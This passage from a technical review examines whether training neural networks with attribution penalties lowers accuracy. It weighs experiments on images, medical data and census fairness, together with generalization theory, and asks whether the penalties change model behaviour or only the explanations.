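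The trade-off was often mild. With boxes for only 25 training photographs, the share of attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23 percentage points, while the F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms, fell by 0.3 points. Some networks improved on both measures, and one gained 7.2 points in attribution share and 1.4 in F1. However, Rao and colleagues picked these networks from many checkpoints at three penalty weights and compared them with a single baseline model, which favors the penalized networks.

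### Accuracy as the penalty grows

In Ross and colleagues' 2017 experiment, test accuracy was highest when the two loss terms were similar in size, and it fell to chance when λ was much larger. The training data contained a shortcut that the test data lacked, so a moderate penalty could improve test accuracy. The drop at large λ does not depend on the shortcut, and it also appears in experiments where the test data resemble the training data.

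Erion and colleagues measured how accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed with λ, the weight on their smoothness penalty. They tried 20 values, each ten times the one before. Without the penalty, accuracy was 0.930, averaged over five random starting points. It was 0.925 at λ = 0.0001 and 0.85 at λ = 0.001. At λ = 0.01 the network did no better than chance, which is 0.10 for ten classes. Accuracy collapsed at the same value with a smoothness penalty on plain input gradients. The steps are too large to show whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly between 0.001 and 0.01.

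Even if the fall is sudden, there may be good compromises that no value of λ can reach. Suppose three networks are available. The first has a task loss of 0.1 and a penalty of 1, the second 0.5 and 0.6, and the third 0.8 and 0. The first network has the lowest total loss for λ below 0.7, and the third does for λ above 0.7. The second never does, although it has a smaller penalty than the first and a smaller task loss than the third. All three are on the Pareto front, the set of networks for which no available alternative is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Bertsimas and colleagues point out that minimizing a weighted sum of two goals cannot find the non-convex parts of this front. A designer who wants the second network has to set a limit on the penalty and minimize the task loss within it.

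Erion and colleagues found smaller drops on other images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 0.9925 to 0.9836 with λ = 0.01, which more than doubled the error rate, from 0.75% to 1.64%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they took a finished network and continued training it with the penalty. Its accuracy fell from 0.709 to 0.699 after one epoch, and to 0.674 after another quarter of an epoch with twice the λ. The penalty may not explain the whole ImageNet drop, because the comparison is with the original network rather than one given the same extra training without the penalty.

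One possible explanation for the lost accuracy comes from earlier research, which found that image classifiers gain some of their accuracy from patterns that are predictive but fragile and hard for people to interpret. A network trained to spread its attribution smoothly over neighboring pixels uses these patterns less, so it tolerates noise better but loses accuracy on clean test images, where the patterns still work. This is the strongest practical argument that enforcing explanations reduces accuracy, because the penalty discourages the network from using features that predict the label.

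### The cost in two image studies from 2026

More recent experiments with large pretrained networks found much smaller drops. In July 2026 Jiao and colleagues published a full set of results for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. Their penalty, which needs no gradient maps, increases when the important regions differ before and after a flip or similar change to the image. Stability in the table measures how much these regions overlap before and after flipping, and higher values are better.

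| λ | Accuracy | Drop in percentage points | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9360 | – | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.9346 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 0.10 | 0.9332 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | 0.9316 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 1.00 | 0.9282 | 0.78 | 0.34 |

Accuracy falls slowly with each increase in λ. The smallest penalty doubles stability and lowers accuracy by 0.14 points. Raising λ further, to 0.50, lowers accuracy by another 0.30 points without improving stability. Jiao and colleagues prefer λ = 0.10, partly because the important regions then overlap more often with the labeled object.

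Jiao and colleagues also tested two earlier methods, GC and CGC, which train networks to give consistent attributions but compute those attributions from gradients. On ImageNet-100, these methods lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.4 points, while the search method lowered it by less than 0.3 points. They attribute the difference to the quality of the attributions, since a gradient map may not reflect what the network relies on. But they trained GC and CGC with a learning rate four times as high as the one they used for their own method, and a high learning rate alone can damage a pretrained network. So the comparison cannot show how much of the drop in accuracy came from using gradients.

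On the full ImageNet, continued training without a penalty gave an accuracy of 82.15%. GC and CGC did slightly better, at about 82.5%, as did the search method, at 82.58%. Four other methods for improving or stabilizing explanations scored between 77.2% and 79.8%, a loss of 2.3 to 5.0 points. With the same architecture and training data, accuracy can thus rise slightly or fall by several points, depending on the method and its settings.

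*Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) studied a gradient-based penalty on chest X-rays. Radiologists had drawn boxes around signs of disease, and the penalty was the share of the most important half of the attribution map that lay outside the boxes. For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, a penalty weight of 0.25 lowered peak validation accuracy by about 1%.

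They then trained networks for seven diseases, using seven versions of the penalty and weights of 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00. As the weight rose, median test accuracy stayed about the same, the mean fell slightly, and the results became more spread out. Most networks were therefore hardly affected, while a minority lost noticeably more accuracy. A hospital that trains a single network for one disease cannot tell from the median whether its network will be in that minority.

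A stronger penalty also went with worse compliance on the test images, contrary to what the proof would suggest. Faruqui and Dubey report the share of the most important half of the map that lies inside the boxes, which is exactly one minus the penalty, and this share fell as the weight rose. The proof rules this out for exact minimizers on training data, so either the optimization fell short or the compliance did not carry over to new images. One reason may be that the penalty, as written in the paper, counts pixels above a threshold. Such a count gives the optimizer no gradient to follow, so the training code presumably uses a smoother version. At least over this range of weights, the networks that lost accuracy gained little by the measure that the penalty targets.

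### How the choice of λ shapes the reported cost

The drop in accuracy that a paper reports depends heavily on its rule for picking λ. Using the same penalty and network on CIFAR-10, Erion and colleagues found a drop of 8 percentage points with their 10% rule and half a point with their 1% rule. If the steps between values of λ are small enough, rules of this kind produce a drop close to the largest one the researchers were willing to accept.

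Choosing λ for the best validation accuracy, as in Di Cecco's search on the housing data, instead makes the constraint look less harmful to accuracy. If λ = 0 is among the options, the chosen network cannot do worse than the baseline on the validation data, so the reported drop in accuracy will be close to zero or negative.

Choosing λ for the best attributions alone is no safer. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that attributions can look most robust after a network has stopped working. One method they compared, which smooths a network's activation functions after training, gave ResNet-50 attributions that an attacker could hardly change, but the network's accuracy was 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

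Ross and colleagues' rule sets λ so that the two loss terms are similar in size, without measuring accuracy. But this ties λ to the scale of the penalty, which has no fixed relation to how much the penalized features matter for prediction. Two penalties that start at the same size can therefore reduce accuracy by very different amounts.

Rao and colleagues trained each type of network with three values of λ, evaluated every checkpoint on validation data, and kept those that no other checkpoint beat on both classification and attribution. They plotted the test results of this whole set instead of choosing a single λ, so a reader can pick the level of compliance that an application needs and read off the accuracy. The linear example shows why this comparison is needed. With only three values of λ the curve is rough, but it doesn't depend on how much accuracy the researchers considered acceptable.

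### Whether the small drops are real

Differences in random seeds, the numbers that set the starting parameters and the order of the examples, are unlikely to explain the strict rule's drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy fell from 0.930 to 0.925, and each average came from five runs with a standard deviation of 0.002. The standard error of the difference is about 0.0013, so the drop is roughly four times what chance would typically produce. Researchers who doubt that the constraints reduce accuracy therefore can't dismiss this result on the grounds that drops of a fraction of a percentage point are no larger than the variation between ordinary runs.

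Chance is a more convincing explanation for a single row of the ImageNet-100 table. Jiao and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor error bars. If their runs varied as much as those on CIFAR-10, two runs of the same method would typically differ by about 0.28 points, the same as the drop at λ = 0.10. The size of the test set adds more uncertainty. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so 100 classes give 5,000 images, and a drop of 0.28 points amounts to 14 of them. If there were 150 images that only one of two equally good networks got right, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 12 images between their scores.

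The table as a whole is harder to explain by chance. Accuracy falls at each of the four steps, and if λ had no effect, five independent results would fall in this order only 1 time in 120. The drop at λ = 1.00 is also larger, at 39 images. The penalty probably does reduce accuracy, but at moderate λ the reduction is too small to measure with a single pair of runs.

The 1% drop on chest X-rays is weaker evidence. It comes from one pair of training curves for one disease, and it compares the highest point of each curve, which depends partly on chance. The datasets were also small, with about 1,000 to 3,000 positive images per disease and an equal number of negative ones. If a fifth of the smallest dataset was used for validation, a 1% difference would be about four images.

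## The view that it costs nothing or improves accuracy

Measured drops in accuracy are often small, and some researchers expect no drop, or even a gain. They argue mainly that, because training data are limited, a constraint can improve accuracy by reducing overfitting.

### Approximation error and estimation error

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, worked out when this happens. They don't define interpretability. Instead, they suppose that someone has judged every classifier a learning algorithm could produce as either acceptable or not. One algorithm picks the classifier with the fewest training mistakes from the full set, and another picks the one with the fewest from the acceptable subset. For either algorithm, the share of new examples that its classifier gets wrong has two parts:

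error = approximation error + estimation error.

The approximation error is the error of the best classifier in the set. The estimation error is the additional error from choosing a classifier using limited data, since a classifier can do well on the training examples partly by luck. A constraint only removes classifiers from the set, so it never lowers the approximation error. It improves accuracy only if it reduces the estimation error by more than it raises the approximation error.

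The estimation error depends on the number of training examples, m, and the capacity of the set, C, which measures how many different labelings the set can produce. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest collection of inputs that the set can label in every possible way. In standard theory, the estimation error is at most roughly a constant times √(C/m), and a subset never has a larger VC dimension than the full set.

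Suppose the estimation error is exactly √(C/m), where the capacity C is 400 for the full set and 100 for the acceptable subset, and the constraint raises the approximation error from 0.10 to 0.15.

| Training examples | Error without the constraint | Error with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 |
| 40,000 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.16 |

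The same constraint raises accuracy with 10,000 examples, makes no difference with 40,000 and lowers it with a million. Dziugaite and colleagues describe these cases in general terms. When the data far exceed the capacity of the full set of classifiers, both estimation errors are close to zero, so the constraint lowers accuracy unless the acceptable subset contains a classifier about as good as the best one overall. With less data, the constraint can raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged. They conclude that published reports of trade-offs and of gains don't contradict each other. Under the theory, any benefit should shrink as the training set grows.

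The √(C/m) rule has an exception that favors the unconstrained algorithm. When a set contains a classifier that makes almost no mistakes, the set's estimation error can fall much faster, in proportion to C/m. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, the full set has a capacity of 100 and contains such a classifier, and the acceptable subset has a capacity of 25 and doesn't. The formulas give an estimation error of 0.01 for the full set and 0.05 for the subset. The constraint then increases both parts of the error, even though it cuts the capacity to a quarter.

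A constraint can also make a good classifier harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule that answers yes if all the conditions on at least one of three lists hold. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always learn such rules if its output must have the same form. An efficient algorithm does exist if the output may be a much longer formula, though that formula is no more accurate than the short rule.

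### How well the theory fits attribution penalties

This theory describes a fixed set of allowed classifiers, while an attribution penalty is soft. But if training finds the exact minimum of the total loss, the resulting network also has the lowest task loss among all networks whose penalty is no higher than its own. In principle, then, training with a penalty amounts to training with a limit on the penalty, and a larger λ sets a tighter limit.

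A more serious problem is that Dziugaite and colleagues assume that the allowed set doesn't depend on the training examples, though it can depend on judgments based on separate, held-out data. Most attribution penalties use the training inputs themselves, so a different sample would allow different networks. Suppose someone looks at the training data and then allows only the network that overfits them most. A set with one member has the smallest possible capacity, so the theory would predict similar errors on training and new examples, which is false for this network. Dziugaite and colleagues leave constraints that depend on the training sample as an open problem.

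The bounds also cover the worst case in each set, and the paper points out that the classifier an algorithm returns may do much better. If a constraint excludes only networks that ordinary training would never have produced, it improves the bound without improving accuracy.

### A bound for constraints on explanations

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, address the dependence on the sample. They treat the annotated examples as a random sample, which indicates how well a network satisfies the constraint on inputs in general. Let φ(h, x) measure how badly network h violates the constraint at input x, with 0 for no violation. Given n labeled examples and k examples with constraints, training looks for the network with the fewest mistakes among those whose average violation on the k examples is at most τ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of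 this network h on new data satisfies

err(h) ≤ err(h\*) + 2Rₙ(H₊) + 2√(ln(4/δ) / 2n),

ε = 2Rₖ(G) + √(ln(4/δ) / 2k).

Here ε is the margin of error from judging compliance on only k examples. H₊ is the set of networks whose average violation over all inputs is at most τ + ε, and h\* is the best network with an average violation of at most τ − ε. Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the members of a set can fit n random labels. G is the set of violation functions φ(h, ·), one for each network.

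The error is at most the sum of three terms: the error of the best network under a slightly stricter constraint, a term for the flexibility that a slightly looser constraint leaves, and a term for chance. The bound for ordinary training has the same form but uses the full set of networks in the first two terms. A constraint therefore reduces the flexibility term and may raise the first term, as in the decomposition above. The argument needs only that both sample averages are close to their long-run values, so it also works if the annotated examples are the training examples.

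The bound needs a fair number of annotations. If the violation measure runs from 0 to 1 and δ is 0.05, the second part of ε alone is 0.33 with 20 annotated examples and 0.05 with 1,000. If ε is larger than τ, no network satisfies the stricter constraint, and the bound gives no information.

For linear models, Pukdee and colleagues calculated how much flexibility a constraint removes. They assume that the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and that the weight vector has length at most B. The constraint requires the weight vector, which is also the model's input gradient, to lie within an angle τ of a given reference vector. Without the constraint, the standard limit on the complexity is B/√n. The constraint multiplies this limit by

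sin(τ) × p + (1 − p)/2, with p = erf(√d × sin(τ) / √2),

where erf is the error function, so p is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within √d × sin(τ) of zero.

For 100 dimensions and an angle of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), √d × sin(τ) is 0.998 and p is 0.682. The factor is 0.0998 × 0.682 + 0.318/2, or about 0.23. Because the complexity limit is proportional to 1/√n, a model without the constraint would need about 19 times as many labeled examples to reach the same value. The formula is loose for very small angles. At 0.01 radians it gives 0.46, even though a tighter constraint can't allow more flexibility.

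This large saving requires a very informative constraint. Two random directions in 100 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a reference within 6 degrees of the right direction already contains most of the solution. If the reference is 0.3 radians from the true direction, the closest allowed model is still off by 0.2 radians and misclassifies 0.2/π of the inputs, or 6.4%, however much data it is trained on.

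Pukdee and colleagues also studied networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU units, where the absolute values of the output weights sum to at most B. The constraint keeps the input gradient within τ of a reference network's gradient almost everywhere. Their bound improves on the standard one only if τ is below 2B/(3m). With B = 10, that threshold is about 0.067 for 100 hidden units and 0.0067 for 1,000. They prove no such result for the deep networks used in most experiments on attribution penalties.

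### Experiments with gradient constraints

Pukdee and colleagues first tested perfect explanations. They drew inputs from a normal distribution and labeled them with a randomly generated model. The learner received the exact gradient of that model at 20 inputs, along with 1,000 unlabeled inputs and a varying number of labeled ones. When the model was linear, the gradient gave its slope, so the learner only had to learn the constant term. Averaged over five random seeds, the networks trained with this information had much lower errors than those trained on labels alone.

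For networks with one hidden layer, one study compared an ordinary penalty with a method that alternates between two steps. The first step finds a network that satisfies the constraint and makes similar predictions to the current one on unlabeled inputs. The second trains a network on the true labels and the first network's predictions. The alternating method was the most accurate when labels were scarce. With enough labels, it was no more accurate than self-training, which also learns from predictions on unlabeled inputs but doesn't use the constraint. Networks trained with the ordinary penalty satisfied the constraint less well on new inputs than those trained with the alternating method.

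Real explanations are rarely perfect, so they also tested rough ones on two text datasets, from YouTube and Yelp. The explanations came from the approximate gradients of a simple rule, such as one that treats the word "delicious" as a sign of a positive review. With 500 unlabeled texts, 150 texts with explanations and 40 random seeds, the alternating method was the most accurate in most settings they tried. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because they set τ to 0, which makes the bound vacuous. The gain also doesn't come only from restricting the network, since a rule that recognizes positive words carries some information about the labels.

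### Many equally accurate networks

A second argument applies even when data are plentiful. Many different networks can have about the same accuracy on a dataset, and ordinary training picks one of them without regard to its attributions. If another has acceptable attributions, a penalty can steer training towards it without reducing accuracy. The approximation error in the decomposition then barely rises. This explains how a constraint can leave accuracy unchanged, but it is no reason to expect a gain on test data that resemble the training data.

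Ross and colleagues looked for such alternatives with "find-another-explanation", the same repeated masking that had stopped the network from using either rule in their artificial images. After each round, they added to the mask every feature whose gradient was at least 67% of the largest in the same example, typically 2% to 5% of the features. The number of rounds before accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing roughly measures how redundant the data are.

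In one test, they combined 4 flower measurements with 30 tumor measurements in each of 100 artificial examples, so that either group could help predict the class. The first network relied heavily on the flower measurements. Ordinary training gave an average test accuracy of 92%, which fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. Networks from later rounds relied less on the flower measurements and were more accurate when these were removed. But their training accuracy was lower, so the tumor measurements were not a perfect substitute.

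On the digits with a gray square in the corner, the second network already matched the accuracy of an ordinary network on normal digits, even though no one had annotated the squares. By the last round, the networks had started to use the squares again on some images, presumably because the growing mask now covered much of the digits.

These experiments show that training can reach accurate alternatives that it would normally miss, but they don't show that any of them will satisfy a particular target. On CIFAR-10, for example, even a weak smoothness penalty lowered accuracy by half a point, so training with that penalty did not find an equally accurate, smoother network.

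### Drug response and mortality

The best evidence that an attribution penalty can raise accuracy on ordinary test data comes from two medical experiments by Erion and colleagues. In the first, they predicted how strongly cancer drugs would act on cells from patients with acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. The data covered 30,816 combinations of 218 patients and 145 drugs. The network received the activity of a patient's genes and the identity of the drug. No patient in the test set appeared in the training set. They applied their graph penalty for related genes, and took the relationships from a public database.

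Ten networks trained with the penalty had a higher average R², the share of the variation in drug response that the predictions explain, than ten trained without it (p = 0.002). The reported t statistic of 3.59 implies a gain of about 1.6 times the standard deviation between training runs.

Several controls make other explanations less likely:

- The penalized networks had trained for five more epochs, but the same extra training without the penalty made no significant difference (p = 0.76).
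- A penalty based on a graph with randomly placed connections didn't significantly change accuracy either (p = 0.23), which suggests that the gain depended on the biological information.
- The same penalty on input gradients instead of expected gradients gave no significant improvement.

The random graph is the most informative control because it keeps the form of the penalty but removes the knowledge in it. But Erion and colleagues compared each graph with ordinary training and didn't report testing the real graph directly against the random one. With ten runs per group, the random graph's t statistic of 1.25 still corresponds to a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations from ordinary training. The p-values also cover only variation between training runs. The test set contained about 44 patients, and a different selection might have given a smaller or larger gain.

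In the second experiment, they used 35 variables, such as age, vital signs and blood tests, to predict whether patients would survive for ten years. They trained on only 100 patients with their Gini penalty, which favors sparse attributions. They used 100 more patients to tune the penalty weight and tested on the rest of a dataset of about 13,000. They repeated this 200 times with new random samples.

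The performance measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher survival score than a randomly chosen patient who died. The attribution penalty gave a higher average ROC-AUC than ordinary training and every standard regularizer tested, with p-values below 0.0001. The experiment used few examples and a large network, the setting where the theory predicts the largest benefit. It didn't include larger training sets, so it can't show whether the benefit shrinks with more data.

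### How the gain changes with more data

Ross and colleagues varied the number of training examples on their small artificial images, each made up of 75 numbers. With a mask on everything except the four corner pixels, the network had only 12 of these numbers to rely on and reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples. Without a mask, it needed almost 10,000. The mask gave the network nearly the whole answer, so this reduction in examples is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

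Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, tested a related method over a range of dataset sizes. With each training image, the network received a small highlighted region that was enough to determine the label. Ordinary training on the labels alternated with a step that adjusted an extra layer so that the internal features for the full image resembled those for the highlighted region alone. Because this method constrains internal features instead of attributions, the results are only indirect evidence about attribution penalties. The table shows average test accuracy over 30 runs on simple drawings of foxes and cats, which differ in head shape.

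| Training images | Labels only | Labels and highlighted regions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59.4% | 75.0% | 15.6 |
| 100 | 62.1% | 79.9% | 17.8 |
| 300 | 70.7% | 84.8% | 14.1 |
| 500 | 75.4% | 87.4% | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 83.7% | 90.3% | 6.6 |
| 1,500 | 88.1% | 92.0% | 3.9 |

From 100 images upward, the gain shrinks steadily, as the theory predicts. But the regions removed between a third and a half of the remaining errors at every size. One would expect this if the constraint reduced the estimation error by a constant factor and hardly raised the approximation error.

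Highlighting regions also costs money that could pay for more labels. Tao and Shokri estimate 1.2 cents for a label and 3.6 cents for a region, so an image with both costs as much as four labels. With 100 such images, the network reached 79.9% accuracy. The same money would pay for labels on 400 images, which would give between 70.7% and 75.4%. With 300 images that have both, the alternative is 1,200 labeled images, and the two options perform about equally well. This comparison leaves out the cost of collecting images, which would favor highlighting regions when new images are scarce.

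They also tested the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues and wrote that it rarely beat training on labels alone. In their final results on balanced training sets, however, the penalty had the higher average accuracy in four of nine comparisons, including both on photographs of two similar bird species. Most differences in either direction were small compared with the variation between runs.

### Weakly regularized baselines

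Any regularizer that reduces flexibility can lower estimation error. If researchers compare a network trained with an attribution penalty to a poorly regularized one, they may credit the attributions with a gain that ordinary methods would also have produced. Such a gain can be large. Mehrpanah and colleagues' networks gained seven points from a gradient penalty, but almost as much from a better learning rate.

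Erion and colleagues' mortality experiment allows a direct check because they tuned the alternatives as carefully as the attribution penalty, trying 121 settings for each. The t statistics below compare the attribution penalty with five of these alternatives over the same 200 samples. Dividing each by √200 gives the average advantage divided by its standard deviation across samples.

| Alternative | t statistic | Average advantage in standard deviations |
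|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 22.2 | 1.57 |
| L1 penalty on input gradients | 18.3 | 1.29 |
| Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training | 17.1 | 1.21 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 13.1 | 0.92 |
| L1 penalty on all weights | 4.3 | 0.31 |

Part of the attribution penalty's advantage over an unregularized network therefore came from regularization in general. If the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, a network trained with the attribution penalty would beat an unregularized network in about 94% of samples, but would beat a network with an L1 penalty on its weights in only about 62%. The advantage over the L1 penalty holds on average, but a hospital with a single sample of 100 patients could easily find that the L1 penalty does better.

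The drug-response experiment had a stronger baseline. Before adding the attribution penalty, Erion and colleagues tuned the network's size, its learning rate, the length of training and an L1 penalty on its weights. The attribution penalty still improved on this tuned network, so poor regularization is unlikely to explain the gain.

The objection is stronger against Tao and Shokri's results. They tried three learning rates for each step of their own method, but report no such search for training on labels alone. On the drawings, they used a rate of 0.01 for labels alone and 0.001 for their own method on balanced data. The label-only results also varied widely. With 1,000 drawings, their accuracy averaged 83.7% with a standard deviation of 11.6 points, while the standard deviation for Tao and Shokri's method was 1.7 points. Three failed runs at 50% and 27 successful ones at 87.4% would produce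 almost exactly the label-only average and standard deviation. If that is what happened, more than half of the method's 6.6-point gain came from avoiding failed runs, and a lower learning rate might have avoided them without any highlighted regions.

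## The view that the penalty changes the explanation more than the model

If accuracy drops only slightly, the network may have found an accurate way to satisfy the constraint. Alternatively, training may have changed the attributions but left the network's decisions almost as they were, in which case the drop is small only because the penalty enforced very little.

### How attributions can move while predictions stay the same

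Suppose a feature x records whether a shortcut is present, so its value is always 0 or 1. A network that outputs f(x) = x has an input gradient of 1 on every example. A network that outputs f(x) = 3x² − 2x³ also gives 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, but its gradient, 6x − 6x², is zero at both points. Moving from the first function to the second eliminates a gradient penalty, although the network still uses the shortcut exactly as before. The gradient depends on the network's output at values such as 0.99, which never occur in the data, so training can change the gradient without changing any prediction on the data. If half the examples contain the shortcut, its SHAP value at x = 1 is 0.5 for both networks.

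Overlapping features have a similar effect. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, a network that outputs 2x₁ and one that outputs 2x₂ agree on every example, but their attributions fall entirely on different features. Here the attributions do describe a real difference between the networks, because changing x₁ alone would change only the first network's output.

### An experiment with known shortcuts

Dembinsky and colleagues built images in which they knew where the useful information was. Each image shows an item of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures in ten classes, on top of a photograph from CIFAR-10. The clothing varies in size, angle and position, and the network has to identify the item.

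They then added one of three shortcuts: a colored square in the upper-left corner, a type of background that went with the class, or a color tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. Another version of the dataset had no shortcut. Each version had 20,000 training images and two test sets of 5,000 images each. One test set had the same shortcut as the training data, and the other had the shortcut assigned at random.

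The experiment compared two attribution penalties with two methods that change the training images. One penalty grows with the share of the attribution outside the object, and the other with the mismatch between the attribution map and the object's mask. Both use input gradients, scaled so that each map sums to 1. *Object-only training* adds a cross-entropy term for a copy of the image with the clothing on a uniform background. *Covered-object training* hides the clothing behind a circle and trains the network to give all classes equal probability. A final variant combined all four.

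Dembinsky and colleagues tested these methods on ResNet18, a small convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a pretrained ViT-B/16. They tried five penalty weights between 0.05 and 1, each with five random starting points, and compared the medians with those of ten ordinary runs.

### The effect on accuracy

Ordinary networks used the shortcuts. As the match between shortcut and class became stronger, their accuracy rose on test images with the same shortcut and fell on images with a random one. Accuracy on the random images therefore measures how well each method corrected this reliance on shortcuts.

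The attribution penalties raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points, while object-only training raised it by up to 4.8, so the same masks could produce a much larger gain in accuracy. This comparison is more informative than comparing the 1.6-point gain with the 14-point increase in attribution on the object, because there is no reason to expect accuracy and attribution to rise by the same amount.

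Most of the gains came when the shortcut was strong. When it was weak or absent, there was little to correct, and no method helped much. Object-only training worked best against the corner square and strongly matched backgrounds, because cutting out the object also removes these shortcuts. It helped less against a tint, which remains on the object. The attribution penalties came closer to matching object-only training on tinted images, though their gains were still small. Combining the methods did not combine their benefits, and it often noticeably lowered accuracy on images with the original shortcut.

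Even 1.6 points may be slightly too high. For each method, Dembinsky and colleagues picked the λ with the highest accuracy on the random-shortcut test images and reported accuracy on those same images, which favors the penalized networks. However, they also selected ordinary networks by validation accuracy and penalized networks by total validation loss, including the penalty, which favors the ordinary networks.

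### Which part of the image the networks used

Dembinsky and colleagues measured reliance directly by testing the networks on images with only the clothing and on images with only the shortcut. A network's preference for the clothing is its accuracy on the first set minus its accuracy on the second. For example, a network that scores 70% on clothing alone and 40% on shortcuts alone has a preference of 30 points. If those scores fall to 50% and 10%, the preference rises to 40 points even though the network has become worse at recognizing clothing, so the two accuracies also need to be read separately.

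The ordinary ResNet18 was more accurate with the corner square alone than with the clothing alone, even when the square had matched the class in only half of the training images. Object-only training produced the most reliable shift towards the clothing. The attribution penalties also shifted some networks, but the shifts were smaller and less consistent. Covered-object training sometimes reduced accuracy on shortcuts alone, but often reduced accuracy on clothing as well.

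This test favors the methods that change the training images. Object-only training uses clothing on a uniform background, as the test does, while training with the attribution penalties includes no such images. Covered-object training teaches the network not to choose a class when only the shortcut is visible. The test may therefore exaggerate these shifts. But accuracy on complete images with random shortcuts doesn't have this bias, and object-only training did better on that measure too.

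### Plausibility and fidelity

An attribution's plausibility is how well it matches what a person marked as relevant, and its fidelity is how well it matches the features that drive the output. If a network classifies clothing by a square in the corner of the image and its attribution map highlights the square, the map has high fidelity and low plausibility. A penalty that moved the map to the clothing while the network still relied on the square would raise plausibility and lower fidelity.

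Dembinsky and colleagues mainly measured plausibility as the share of attribution inside the object's mask. The attribution penalties increased this share most, while object-only training improved accuracy most but increased the share only modestly. Viviano and colleagues had likewise found that better-placed attributions don't necessarily improve accuracy on shifted data. The penalties reliably moved attribution onto the object, but by other measures they did not consistently make the maps look more like the object's shape.

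The gains also depended on the attribution method used to check the trained network. Plain gradients, gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients showed similar improvements. The gains were weaker and less consistent for SHAP and two other methods that hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. One would expect this pattern if the penalty had partly changed the gradients without changing what the network uses. But some of the difference may come from resolution. The SHAP values were for about 32 regions per image instead of single pixels, and when a region crosses the edge of the object, some of its attribution always falls outside the object.

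To measure fidelity, Dembinsky and colleagues replaced pixels step by step with a neutral value, once starting with the most important pixels and once with the least important. The score is

score = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1) / n)³,

where n is the number of steps. Mᵢ is 1 if the predicted class is still the same after i steps that start with the most important pixels, and 0 if it has changed. Lᵢ is the same for the order that starts with the least important pixels. The last factor gives early steps more weight. With four steps, the weights are about 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02. If removing the most important pixels changes the prediction at once, and removing the least important ones changes it only at the last step, the score is 1.55. A map with the reverse ranking would score −1.55.

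No training method improved fidelity consistently. The attribution penalties sometimes raised it for gradient-based maps of ResNet18, but less reliably than they raised plausibility. Object-only training often lowered fidelity. When backgrounds matched the class in 95% of images, object-only training made ResNet18 more accurate on random backgrounds and more reliant on the clothing, but fidelity fell for all six attribution methods.

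The combined method gave a similar result when the corner square matched the class in 95% of images. Accuracy on random squares, preference for the clothing and plausibility all rose, while fidelity fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanation moved further towards the clothing than the network's behavior did. They compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people optimize for it.

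The drop in fidelity doesn't prove that the explanations became less accurate. If a network relies on one small square, removing those few pixels changes its prediction, so a map that highlights the square scores well. But a network that recognizes a shirt by its overall shape can lose a few pixels anywhere and still give the same answer, so even a correct map of that network could score lower.

### Limits of the experiment

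Dembinsky and colleagues point out that their artificial shortcuts are simpler than those in real data, such as medical images. They also trained only with plain input gradients, so a penalty on another kind of attribution might change the model's behavior more. They chose the weights in the combined method separately, which may have limited its performance.

The penalty on attribution outside the object typically ranged from the size of the task loss to a hundredth of it, with the smallest values mostly in ViT-B/16. Since λ never exceeded 1, the penalty may have had little influence on some of those networks. Under Ross and colleagues' rule, λ would have been larger. Dembinsky and colleagues consider their range sufficient because small weights already changed the attributions and larger ones added little. But a stronger penalty could still have changed the network's behavior after its gradients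 had stopped changing.

### A constraint on sex that changed few decisions

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, studied a case with overlapping features. They trained a small network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then continued training it with a penalty on the effect of the feature "sex" on its output. The new network had the same test accuracy as the original and made the same prediction for over 98.5% of the roughly 15,000 people in the test set, so the penalty changed fewer than about 230 predictions.

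The Shapley value of sex fell to zero, while those of marital status and household relationship rose. The zero was correct in the sense that changing only a person's recorded sex no longer affected the output. But the network could still use the information about sex that the other two features carry.

The decisions became hardly any fairer by the measure that Begley and colleagues used, the demographic parity difference, which fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. This is the gap between men and women in the average predicted probability of a high income. Closing it requires predictions that are statistically independent of sex, but an attribution of zero shows only that the network doesn't use sex directly.

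They also tested three existing methods that aim to reduce the gap itself. The best accuracy was about 84.7% when the gap could be as large as 0.1, and 83.2% to 83.3% when it could be at most 0.01, a drop of about 1.4 to 1.5 percentage points. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are the highest test accuracies among many runs. Even so, they suggest that the penalty on sex left accuracy unchanged largely because it left most of the gap in place.

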